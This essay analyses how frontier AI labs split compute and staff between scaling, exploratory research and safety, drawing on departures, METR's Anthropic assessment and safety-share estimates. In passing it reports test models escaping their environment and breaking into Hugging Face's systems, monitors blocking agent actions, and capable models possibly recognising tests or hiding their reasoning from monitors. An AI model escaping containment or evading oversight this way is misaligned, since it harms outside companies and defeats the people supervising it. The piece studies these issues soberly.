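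Industry's share of papers can fall without companies publishing less. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of AI preprints written entirely by people in industry rose by about 36% from 2024 to 2025. The number of papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by 38% over the same year, so a rise of that size could leave industry's share roughly unchanged. "Industry" also includes thousands of firms that have nothing to do with frontier models, so a few leading labs could stop publishing their best work without visibly changing these totals.

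Outsiders could learn more if employees were free to describe what their lab leaves out, but contracts can prevent that too. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that staff at DeepMind's London office objected in November 2026 to contract terms that limit public criticism of the company. Most of them had agreed to the terms when they were hired, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting. One employee argued that people often learn about actual and potential harms from AI only through disclosures by staff. The terms cover criticism rather than research papers, and it is unclear whether Google could enforce them. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and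 has already changed new employees' contracts, but the researchers want it to change the older contracts too.

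## What teams, departures and AI agents show

Labs can't easily hide who runs them or who has left, even when they keep their projects secret. Several labs have changed their research leadership since 2025, and some of the researchers who left have explained why.

### Google DeepMind in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google told staff that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became the lab's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president. The same day, Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years at Google to found the company Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*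 (2026).

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis explained the new roles in memos to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wanted time "to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its work on models while shaping the future of AGI and science, and that the new roles would let it do both. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. He wrote in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap.

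Google was under pressure to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had missed three deadlines. DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One of them said that Google usually responds to a failing project with a big reorganisation that reallocates compute and priorities. Dan Shipper, head of the AI subscription company Every, suggested that Hassabis cared more about fundamental directions such as world models, which predict how an environment will change, than about catching up on coding. Google's spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

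Hassabis himself had led the push to concentrate Google DeepMind's work and wanted the lab to ship things quickly, so the change from him to Kavukcuoglu was not simply a change from open-ended research to product management. In an April 2026 interview, he said the 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, had brought in compute and got people "pushing in one direction", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, reported that Kavukcuoglu was already coordinating AI product development across Google in June 2025.

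The AlphaFold team's reassignment is similarly mixed evidence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind reassigned most of the original paper's authors within a year. Some went to Gemini projects, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug discovery company, where their work does not help scale language models.

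When Dean explained why he left Google, he talked about financial interests and didn't say that the company scaled too much. He told the New York Times that his new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Axios understood him to mean that a public company like Google gave him less freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

According to its website, Discovery Loop plans to use "large-scale computational infrastructure" to automate the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and learning from the result, starting with machine learning research. It is therefore not an obvious alternative to scaling either. Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that the company has raised $1.2 billion, employs 43 people, and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Sutskever complained that the labs had all settled on building self-improving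 AI. Discovery Loop's first project is very close to that, so the new competitor may not have added much variety to the labs' research.

### Meta and OpenAI

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, the fundamental research lab that LeCun founded in 2013, but spared the recently formed team building its next large models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told employees that smaller teams would make decisions faster. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that would continue his research on world models, with Meta as a partner.

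In 2025, Meta hired about three people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, according to data that Nolan obtained from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. That makes the cuts look more like a change of direction than an attempt to save money, although the figures cover the whole company and don't show what the new people work on.

Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models, made the most direct complaint when he left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do there. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was shifting resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this and said foundational research still took most of the company's compute.

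Chen's answer is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that all research took only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. He may have meant most of the research compute. In that case, the meaning of his answer depends on what he counts as foundational, which might include a very large reinforcement learning experiment that someone like Tworek might call scaling.

David Silver's departure from DeepMind is the clearest case of a researcher leaving to try something different. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He and Sutton have argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. In January, Kahn (2026) broke the news in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver was founding Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company has since raised $1.1 billion.

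### Scaling, products or a change of employer

These cases are compatible with at least three explanations. Labs may have moved people and chips from exploratory research to bigger models. They may have moved them to products instead, in which case customers and deadlines caused the shift rather than scaling. Or exploratory research may have moved to new companies without shrinking overall.

LeCun's and Tworek's cases fit the first explanation best, since each had a research programme that his employer's main effort didn't serve. The evidence from DeepMind points more towards products. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". But a new Gemini model is both a product and a scaling project, so it might be hard to tell, even from internal memos, whether product work or scaling displaced the exploratory work.

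Investors have backed the third explanation with a lot of money. In 2025, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* already described a group of new labs that advertised their talent rather than their computing power. SSI has raised $3 billion, Discovery Loop $1.2 billion and Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion, for a total of $5.3 billion. If they spent all of it on research compute over three years, they would add about $1.8 billion a year.

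That is still small compared with one large lab's research budget. OpenAI's research compute will cost about $25 billion in 2026 if half of its planned compute spending goes to research. If exploratory work's share of that budget fell by seven percentage points, the loss would be about as much as all three new companies could add. But budgets have grown so fast that exploratory research could lose share and still grow. A lab that gave exploratory research 20% of $5 billion in 2024 and 5% of $25 billion in 2026 would have raised its spending on that work from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. Its researchers could be right that they were being squeezed even though the lab had never spent more on their work.

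Internal records, together with a count across the industry, could separate the three explanations:

| Explanation | Where the lab's people and chips went | Exploratory research across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling displaced it | to larger training runs and the experiments that prepare for them | smaller than it would have been |
| Products displaced it | to product features and to serving customers | smaller than it would have been |
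| It changed employers | to various uses, after the project's leaders had left | about the same, spread over more companies |

The order of events would be especially informative. The lab displaced the work if the project lost its compute before its leader resigned, but the work probably moved elsewhere if the leader resigned first and the project closed because nobody was left to run it.

OpenAI has shown that labs can track compute in this much detail. In August 2026, it restricted experiments on its new Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so most of the chips were in use again within days. If the company also recorded whether the replacement projects tested new methods or refined old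 ones, it would know whether exploratory research expands when a large project loses its chips.

### Why departures are a poor sample

Reporters write about Dean and Silver because they are famous, and fame also lets a researcher raise a billion dollars before having a product. A junior researcher with the same frustrations has to put up with them or quietly find another job. Researchers whose labs fund their unusual ideas generously have little reason to leave, so they don't appear in a sample of departures. Founders also have to persuade investors that their old employer couldn't do what the new company will do.

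Broader figures give a different impression from the famous cases. According to Nolan, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% went to other companies that train very large models. Current and former staff gave reasons that have little to do with the direction of research, including large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

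Departure counts also leave out arrivals. Zeki found that DeepMind's hires fell from about 12 for each departure in 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026, a steep decline, but the lab is still growing. Nolan describes a "net loss" in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. With two joiners for each leaver, though, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It also gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, so it doesn't appear to be giving up everything except Gemini.

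Zeki's data cover 20,900 people at only ten companies, rely on public information, and leave out managers and executives, who are most likely to decide what a lab works on.

### When attention costs compute

Headcounts and departures are useful evidence of how labs divide their effort only if people do the research. Labs increasingly use AI agents to write code, run experiments and check results with limited supervision. Research is AI-led if agents mainly carry it out, but agents now supply a lot of the labour even in research that isn't AI-led.

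OpenAI measured how long agents ran for its research organisation and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, the agents worked less time than the human staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that rate, a team of 100 people would have had the equivalent of 310 full-time agents, which a headcount would not include. An agent's hour isn't worth the same as a researcher's, and some of the agents' hours went on failed attempts.

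Spending has risen even more quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' agent use doubles about monthly. It used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at particular dates, so that rate describes only the most recent period. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Another year at that rate would take the median to about $2.5 million a day, so it can't last long.

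These figures use API prices, which outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the figures, even if agents did no more work. This may have happened in late July, when the median researcher's spending started to climb from roughly $150 a day. Willison (2026) guesses that staff got access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

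Scaling may have crowded out other research by taking up researchers' attention. AI agents change this argument because they can do work that used to require that attention. A lab can now use the same chips to train a larger model or to run agents that look for a different one. As a result, the competition between scaling and new ideas, which used to be mostly for people, is becoming a competition for compute.

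The formula that Tadepalli borrows, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that agents could do all of a researcher's work, and that a lab with research compute *C* spent a fraction *a* of it on agents and the rest on experiments. Its progress would then be proportional to:

(*aC*)^0.55 × ((1 − *a*)*C*)^0.45 = *C* × *a*^0.55 × (1 − *a*)^0.45

Doubling *C* would double the pace, rather than raise it by about 37%, because the lab would be buying both inputs. The pace is highest when *a* is 0.55, so a lab in this position should spend slightly more of its research compute on agents than on the experiments they run.

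No lab has reached that point yet. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The formula also assumes that more agents always help. Epoch AI's head of economics, Philip Trammell, argues that the standard models are wrong to assume this, because there are limits to how far anyone can divide research among many workers and recombine the results (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). For example, a thousand agents can test a thousand settings at once, but they can't start a step that depends on an earlier one until the earlier one is finished.

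Agents could help or hurt exploratory research. They make it less work to try an idea with a 5% chance of working, so a cautious manager might approve 20 such ideas instead of none. But agents do best when a computer can score the result. Discovery Loop expects its approach to work on problems "with measurable outcomes". It is much easier to measure whether a change makes training 3% more efficient than to tell whether a strange new architecture that performs badly today deserves another year.

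### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much agents speed up research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

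METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

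METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the acceleration is 1 and AI supplies 0.8 of it, or 40% of current progress, plus whatever help AI was already giving before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

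By a rough calculation, researchers would have to be about 2.5 times as productive to reach a pace of 2. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI has to multiply it by about 1.67. Under Tadepalli's formula, with experimental compute held fixed, that takes 1.67^(1/0.55) times as much effective labour. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a compatible answer from different data. He argued that the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done, but not eight times as much, because coding is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

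Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on one point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

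OpenAI's spending figures measure an input and METR's index measures a result, but neither shows what kind of research the agents do. Anthropic could have doubled its pace by having agents either refine its existing methods or find better ones. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into phases such as design, coding and analysis. If labs also sorted it by whether a project refines an existing method or tests a new one, outsiders would learn more about their priorities than they can from staff departures.

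## How much research effort reaches safety, and whether scaling is the reason

Anthropic has published the most direct figure for how much of a frontier lab's research is about safety. It estimates that safety research used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety makes up a much larger share of the papers that labs publish, as we would expect if they publish safety work more readily than other work.

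### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic released the estimate in September 2026, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. A joint slowdown would need measurements that other labs could copy, and Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its methods partly for that purpose. Anthropic also argues that the public needs to know more about what happens inside labs while considering whether development should slow. The company expects its numbers to change if the labs agree to coordinate.

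The 6% figure is a deliberately low estimate. According to IT之家, Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers. If the mixed work took another 10% of research compute, counting all of it as safety would raise the share to 16%. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the figure isn't a direct measure of effort.

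News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute within AI-led research. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of compute is about twice as high in AI-led research as in Anthropic's research overall. For example, if AI-led research took a quarter of all research compute, it would account for half of the safety compute, and safety would take only 4% of the compute in the rest of the research. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company considering such a limit would want to know the agents' current share, which gives some support to EconoTimes' version.

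To measure how much of its research is AI-led, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Because Claude judged its own role, any tendency to overrate or underrate itself would distort the result.

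A single week is also a poor guide to a year, because final training runs are concentrated in certain weeks. If a final run used 40 of every 100 units of research compute in the measured week and safety used 6, the same safety work would make up 10% of a week without the run (6 of 60 units). If the measured week had no final run, a later one that added 50 units would reduce safety's share from 6% to 4%. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who could check the numbers and track them over time.

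Even a small share is a lot of money at this scale. If two thirds of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was for research, and safety's share in July was typical, safety research used about $400 million of compute that quarter.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised safety research a much larger share. In July 2023, it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this problem over that period.

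The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI fixed the amount in 2023 while its total compute kept growing. If the team received the same amount of compute every year while OpenAI's total tripled annually, the team's share would fall from 20% to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The team's share would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.

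OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Fortune's sources also said it was unclear whether the compute would arrive in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. That would have made it hard to show within the first year that OpenAI had broken its promise.

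Leike resigned that month, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken charge of alignment research at OpenAI, did the same in August.

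OpenAI later closed two other teams with related purposes. In October 2024, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026, it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team that had worked to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, and moved its members to other jobs. Neither was mainly a technical research team, so the closures provide little evidence about research compute. The end of the superalignment team is more relevant, but a company can close a safety team and continue its projects elsewhere. Leike's complaint and the refused requests are better evidence of a shortage because they directly concern compute.

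### Monitoring is a running cost

In August 2026, OpenAI published another figure of about 20%, which people could easily mistake for the old promise. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this figure is the extra compute needed to run a new system that monitors OpenAI's riskiest work. OpenAI introduced the system after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models.

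The 20% is measured against the work the system covers, which may be a small part of the company's total. If OpenAI monitors a fraction *f* of its compute, monitoring takes this share of the total:

monitoring's share = 0.2*f* / (1 + 0.2*f*)

The share is about 9% if OpenAI monitors half of all compute, about 2% if it monitors a tenth, and would be only about 17% even if it monitored everything.

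Monitoring also serves a different purpose from research. Safety researchers might use compute to find out why a model deceives its users, or to design a better monitor. Running a working monitor protects the company's systems but doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build safer models. The cost of monitoring also rises with the amount of risky work, so a lab could double its spending on monitoring simply by doubling its capability research.

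Most of the compute Anthropic uses to monitor its agents goes on routine checking. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. A system that checks actions before the agents take them had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, but sends only about 50 of them to people. Some of the cases that reach people might lead to new research.

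### Headcounts and grades

Headcounts are scarcer than compute figures, and the best-known ones are old. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. His estimate depends on who is counted. Someone who trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests works on safety, but may not have been among his 30.

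Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in August 2024 that Google DeepMind's main AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. The team therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months. These figures don't show whether its share of the lab rose, since DeepMind was hiring quickly elsewhere too.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Safety researchers are probably a smaller part of the company now, but much of the growth must have been in jobs such as sales and engineering for customers. Safety's share of all staff could therefore have fallen sharply while its share of the research staff stayed the same.

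The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more companies, and grades them on what they do about safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on a set of indicators, and an independent panel reviews the companies. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and none of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might exceed human abilities. The grades can't be converted into shares of research, because a lab could earn a better grade by publishing its safety policy, without hiring any researchers.

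### How scaling could starve safety

The simplest argument that scaling holds back safety research is that safety experiments have to compete for chips with training runs, other research and customers. A capability experiment may lead to a better product within months, while a safety experiment is more likely to reduce a risk that might never materialise, or to find a problem that delays a release. Managers who rank requests for chips by their expected benefit to the company will therefore tend to put safety experiments lower.

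Economists would call part of this benefit an externality, because people outside the company receive it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety project costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the lab would have borne only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the project saves it $5 million, which is less than the project costs. Anthropic (2026) similarly argues in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* that markets direct the improvement of models according to private return, so fields that mostly benefit other people, such as medicine and materials science, get less investment than they deserve. Anthropic doesn't apply the argument to safety research there, but it fits just as well.

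*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Labs have to outpace their rivals to profit from that investment, and public shareholders add to the pressure for better models. Kokotajlo told Mills that AI can't be scaled safely and that companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. He still gives talks to OpenAI staff and says they are still debating internally whether they should stop.

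A lab may want to do more safety research but be unwilling to go first. Suppose two labs are each considering moving a tenth of their compute from capabilities to safety. A lab that moves alone loses business worth 10 to its rival and gains 4 from the reduced risk, a net loss of 6. If both move, neither loses business and each gains 8. Neither lab will move alone, even though both would prefer to move together.

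Anthropic's changes to its own safety policy follow this logic closely. The company had committed to stop training if its models reached a certain capability and it couldn't be sure they would be safe. It dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, finds the same reasoning in the company's filing for investors. He reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve AI that improves itself.

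These sources mostly concern pauses and the speed of development rather than the budget for safety research. A lab could race its competitors and still use a fifth of its compute for safety research. The argument holds only if using compute for safety slows a lab down, which is true of most safety experiments but less true of safety work that customers also want.

### How scaling could feed it

Defenders of the labs reply that much safety research would be impossible without frontier models. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* repeats the company's long-held view that effective safety research needs close contact with these models. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models. A weak model can't escape from a well-built test environment, for example, so testing one wouldn't have revealed how OpenAI's environment would fail.

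This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but a weaker one for each lab to keep building better ones. A lab could study its existing models for another year, and outside researchers could do much of the safety research if labs gave them access. Each new generation of models may bring new dangers along with new chances to study them.

Revenue could also help pay for safety research. A charity couldn't easily spend $400 million in three months on compute for safety research, and a small lab that gave safety 30% of a $100 million annual research budget would spend $30 million a year. People doubted this justification from the beginning. In an online discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an early statement of the company's strategy, one reader suspected that releasing Claude would only add to the race and asked Anthropic to be explicit if the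 purpose was to pay for safety research. Another wondered why Anthropic would need the money, given its existing funding. Someone replied that the company's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone bankrupt about two months before Claude's limited release, and that Google invested about a month after the release.

Customers also pay for some kinds of safety directly. A company that lets an AI agent change its files wants the agent to follow instructions and not delete things. This demand supports research on reliability and resistance to hostile inputs, but most customers won't pay extra for research on whether a much more capable model might deceive its developers. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for its new monitoring, so it is covering that cost itself.

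In October 2026, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, its heavy spending on AI research and its weaker commitments to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply in full. Amodei argued that the company's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible lab raises the standard for the whole industry, and that this works far better if the lab is at the frontier. He listed commercially costly decisions from the past year, including support for a California safety law and strong protections against misuse of its models in biology. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

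Amodei's examples are mostly about policy and safeguards. They show that a lab at the frontier can influence laws and competitors, but not that a successful lab devotes more of its research to safety. The share of compute a lab gives to safety would not measure this influence. A lab that gave 6% of its compute to safety and persuaded three rivals to double their own shares might do more good than one that gave 20% and had no influence.

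Scaling could also help safety in a newer way, by producing models that do safety research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic described an open-ended safety project that nine Claude agents had carried out on their own, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents' compute cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per hour of agent work.

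At that price, Anthropic could run more than a thousand such projects a week on its estimated safety budget. The agents are this good only because the company spent heavily on capabilities. But people chose this task, and it had a clear numerical score. Many safety questions are hard because nobody knows how to score an answer, so the result may not carry over to them.

The two cases are partly compatible, because one is mainly about safety's share and the other about its total amount, which can grow even as the share falls. Whether the public is better off depends on how quickly the risks grow, which a compute budget doesn't measure.

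### When a safety score tracks capability

If scaling by itself made models safer, a small safety budget would be less worrying. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Safetywashing* (2024) by asking whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability doesn't already predict.

They began with the scores of many language models on a set of capability benchmarks. From these they calculated one general capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences among the models. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by general capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is:

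ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed rankings.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. A lab could raise these scores by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety, the practice the study is named after. Other problems did not go away with scale. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had little relation to capability. On a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, more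 capable models were more dangerous.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because truthful models are safer in many situations, whatever made them truthful. The study supports spending a lab's safety budget on the problems that ordinary progress won't solve. The cause of the correlations is also somewhat uncertain. The companies with the most capable models also tend to do the most safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability partly because of that extra work.

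The models in the study were also much weaker than today's and rarely worked as agents. Better moral judgement on a written test gives little assurance about how a model will behave when it runs experiments for days and could hide what it is doing. A more capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make the correlation misleading.

Given these findings, a lab could increase its safety share by relabelling ordinary model improvement as truthfulness research, and the benchmark gains would be real. Westover and Sheffield observe that the simplest rule that resists relabelling would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer a more complicated definition, partly because it lets companies spend their remaining compute on safety. Anthropic's 6% figure is less vulnerable to relabelling because it leaves out mixed work.

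### If a lab scaled less

A lab that scaled less might not use the freed compute for safety, though people who argue that scaling takes resources away from safety usually assume it would. The lab could instead develop new methods, which, like scaling, can improve its products and help it beat its rivals. If commercial pressure keeps the safety share low, that pressure will remain when the lab changes how it improves its models.

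A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that a lab divides its research compute among scaling (*S*), new methods (*N*) and safety (*F*), and wants to maximise a private benefit equal to:

*S*^0.60 × *N*^0.34 × *F*^0.06

The exponents measure how much the lab gains from putting more compute into each activity. For example, 1% more compute for safety raises the benefit by about 0.06%. The best split is in proportion to the exponents, so this lab gives 60% to scaling, 34% to new methods and 6% to safety. The table shows the effect of changing the exponents.

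| Change | Scaling | New methods | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| New methods take over half of scaling's value (exponents 0.30 and 0.64) | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Scaling loses half its value and nothing replaces it (0.30) | 43% | 49% | 9% |
| Safety becomes twice as valuable to the lab (0.12) | 57% | 32% | 11% |

Percentages may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

Safety's share of research effort doesn't rise when new methods replace scaling as the best way to compete. It rises somewhat if scaling becomes less useful and the lab has no good alternative. It rises most when safety becomes more valuable to the lab, which could happen because of a liability law, a serious accident or demanding customers. These results are based on invented numbers, and real labs don't follow a formula.

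Recent events at Anthropic fit this picture. METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance rather than faster growth in training compute, although Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Safety's share was about 6% in the one week Anthropic measured during this period, but there is no comparable figure for an earlier year, so this is only suggestive. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and it writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways.

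OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is closer to an experiment. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's data, most of the chips freed from the Astra experiments soon went to work on other models. Constantin reports that OpenAI also used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems, and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Some of the compute therefore went to safety, though OpenAI's figures don't separate it from the rest. A break-in and a model with worrying hacking skills had made safety more urgent, as in the last row of the table, but the lab hadn't lost interest in scaling.

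A move away from scaling could still help safety in ways that a budget wouldn't show. Slower growth in capabilities would give researchers more time to study each model. Smaller experiments might also leave chips free between runs for safety teams to use, whereas a huge training run can occupy a block of chips for months. And if the new methods were designed with safety in mind, research on them would be partly safety research.

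New methods could also make the problem harder. Many current safety techniques suit language models that write out their reasoning as text, which a person or another model can read. Mills reports that leading models already reveal less about how they reach their answers. If a lab found a better architecture that reasoned without words, monitors that read the text would stop working. Safety researchers would then have to develop replacements while the lab hurried to release the new system. For a while, the lab would need to spend more on safety to stay as safe as before.

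## What share safety research should get, and who should pay

Proposals to give safety research more of a lab's resources differ in the percentage they set. They also differ in whether it applies to the research budget or to all compute. Dario Amodei argues instead for slower development, because it would give safety researchers more time to prepare for each new model.

### What the proposals would fix

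The best-known demand comes from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. A budget share counts safety work even when it needs few chips, but it doesn't limit capability research. A lab that tripled its research budget could spend a third of it on safety and still do far more capability research than before.

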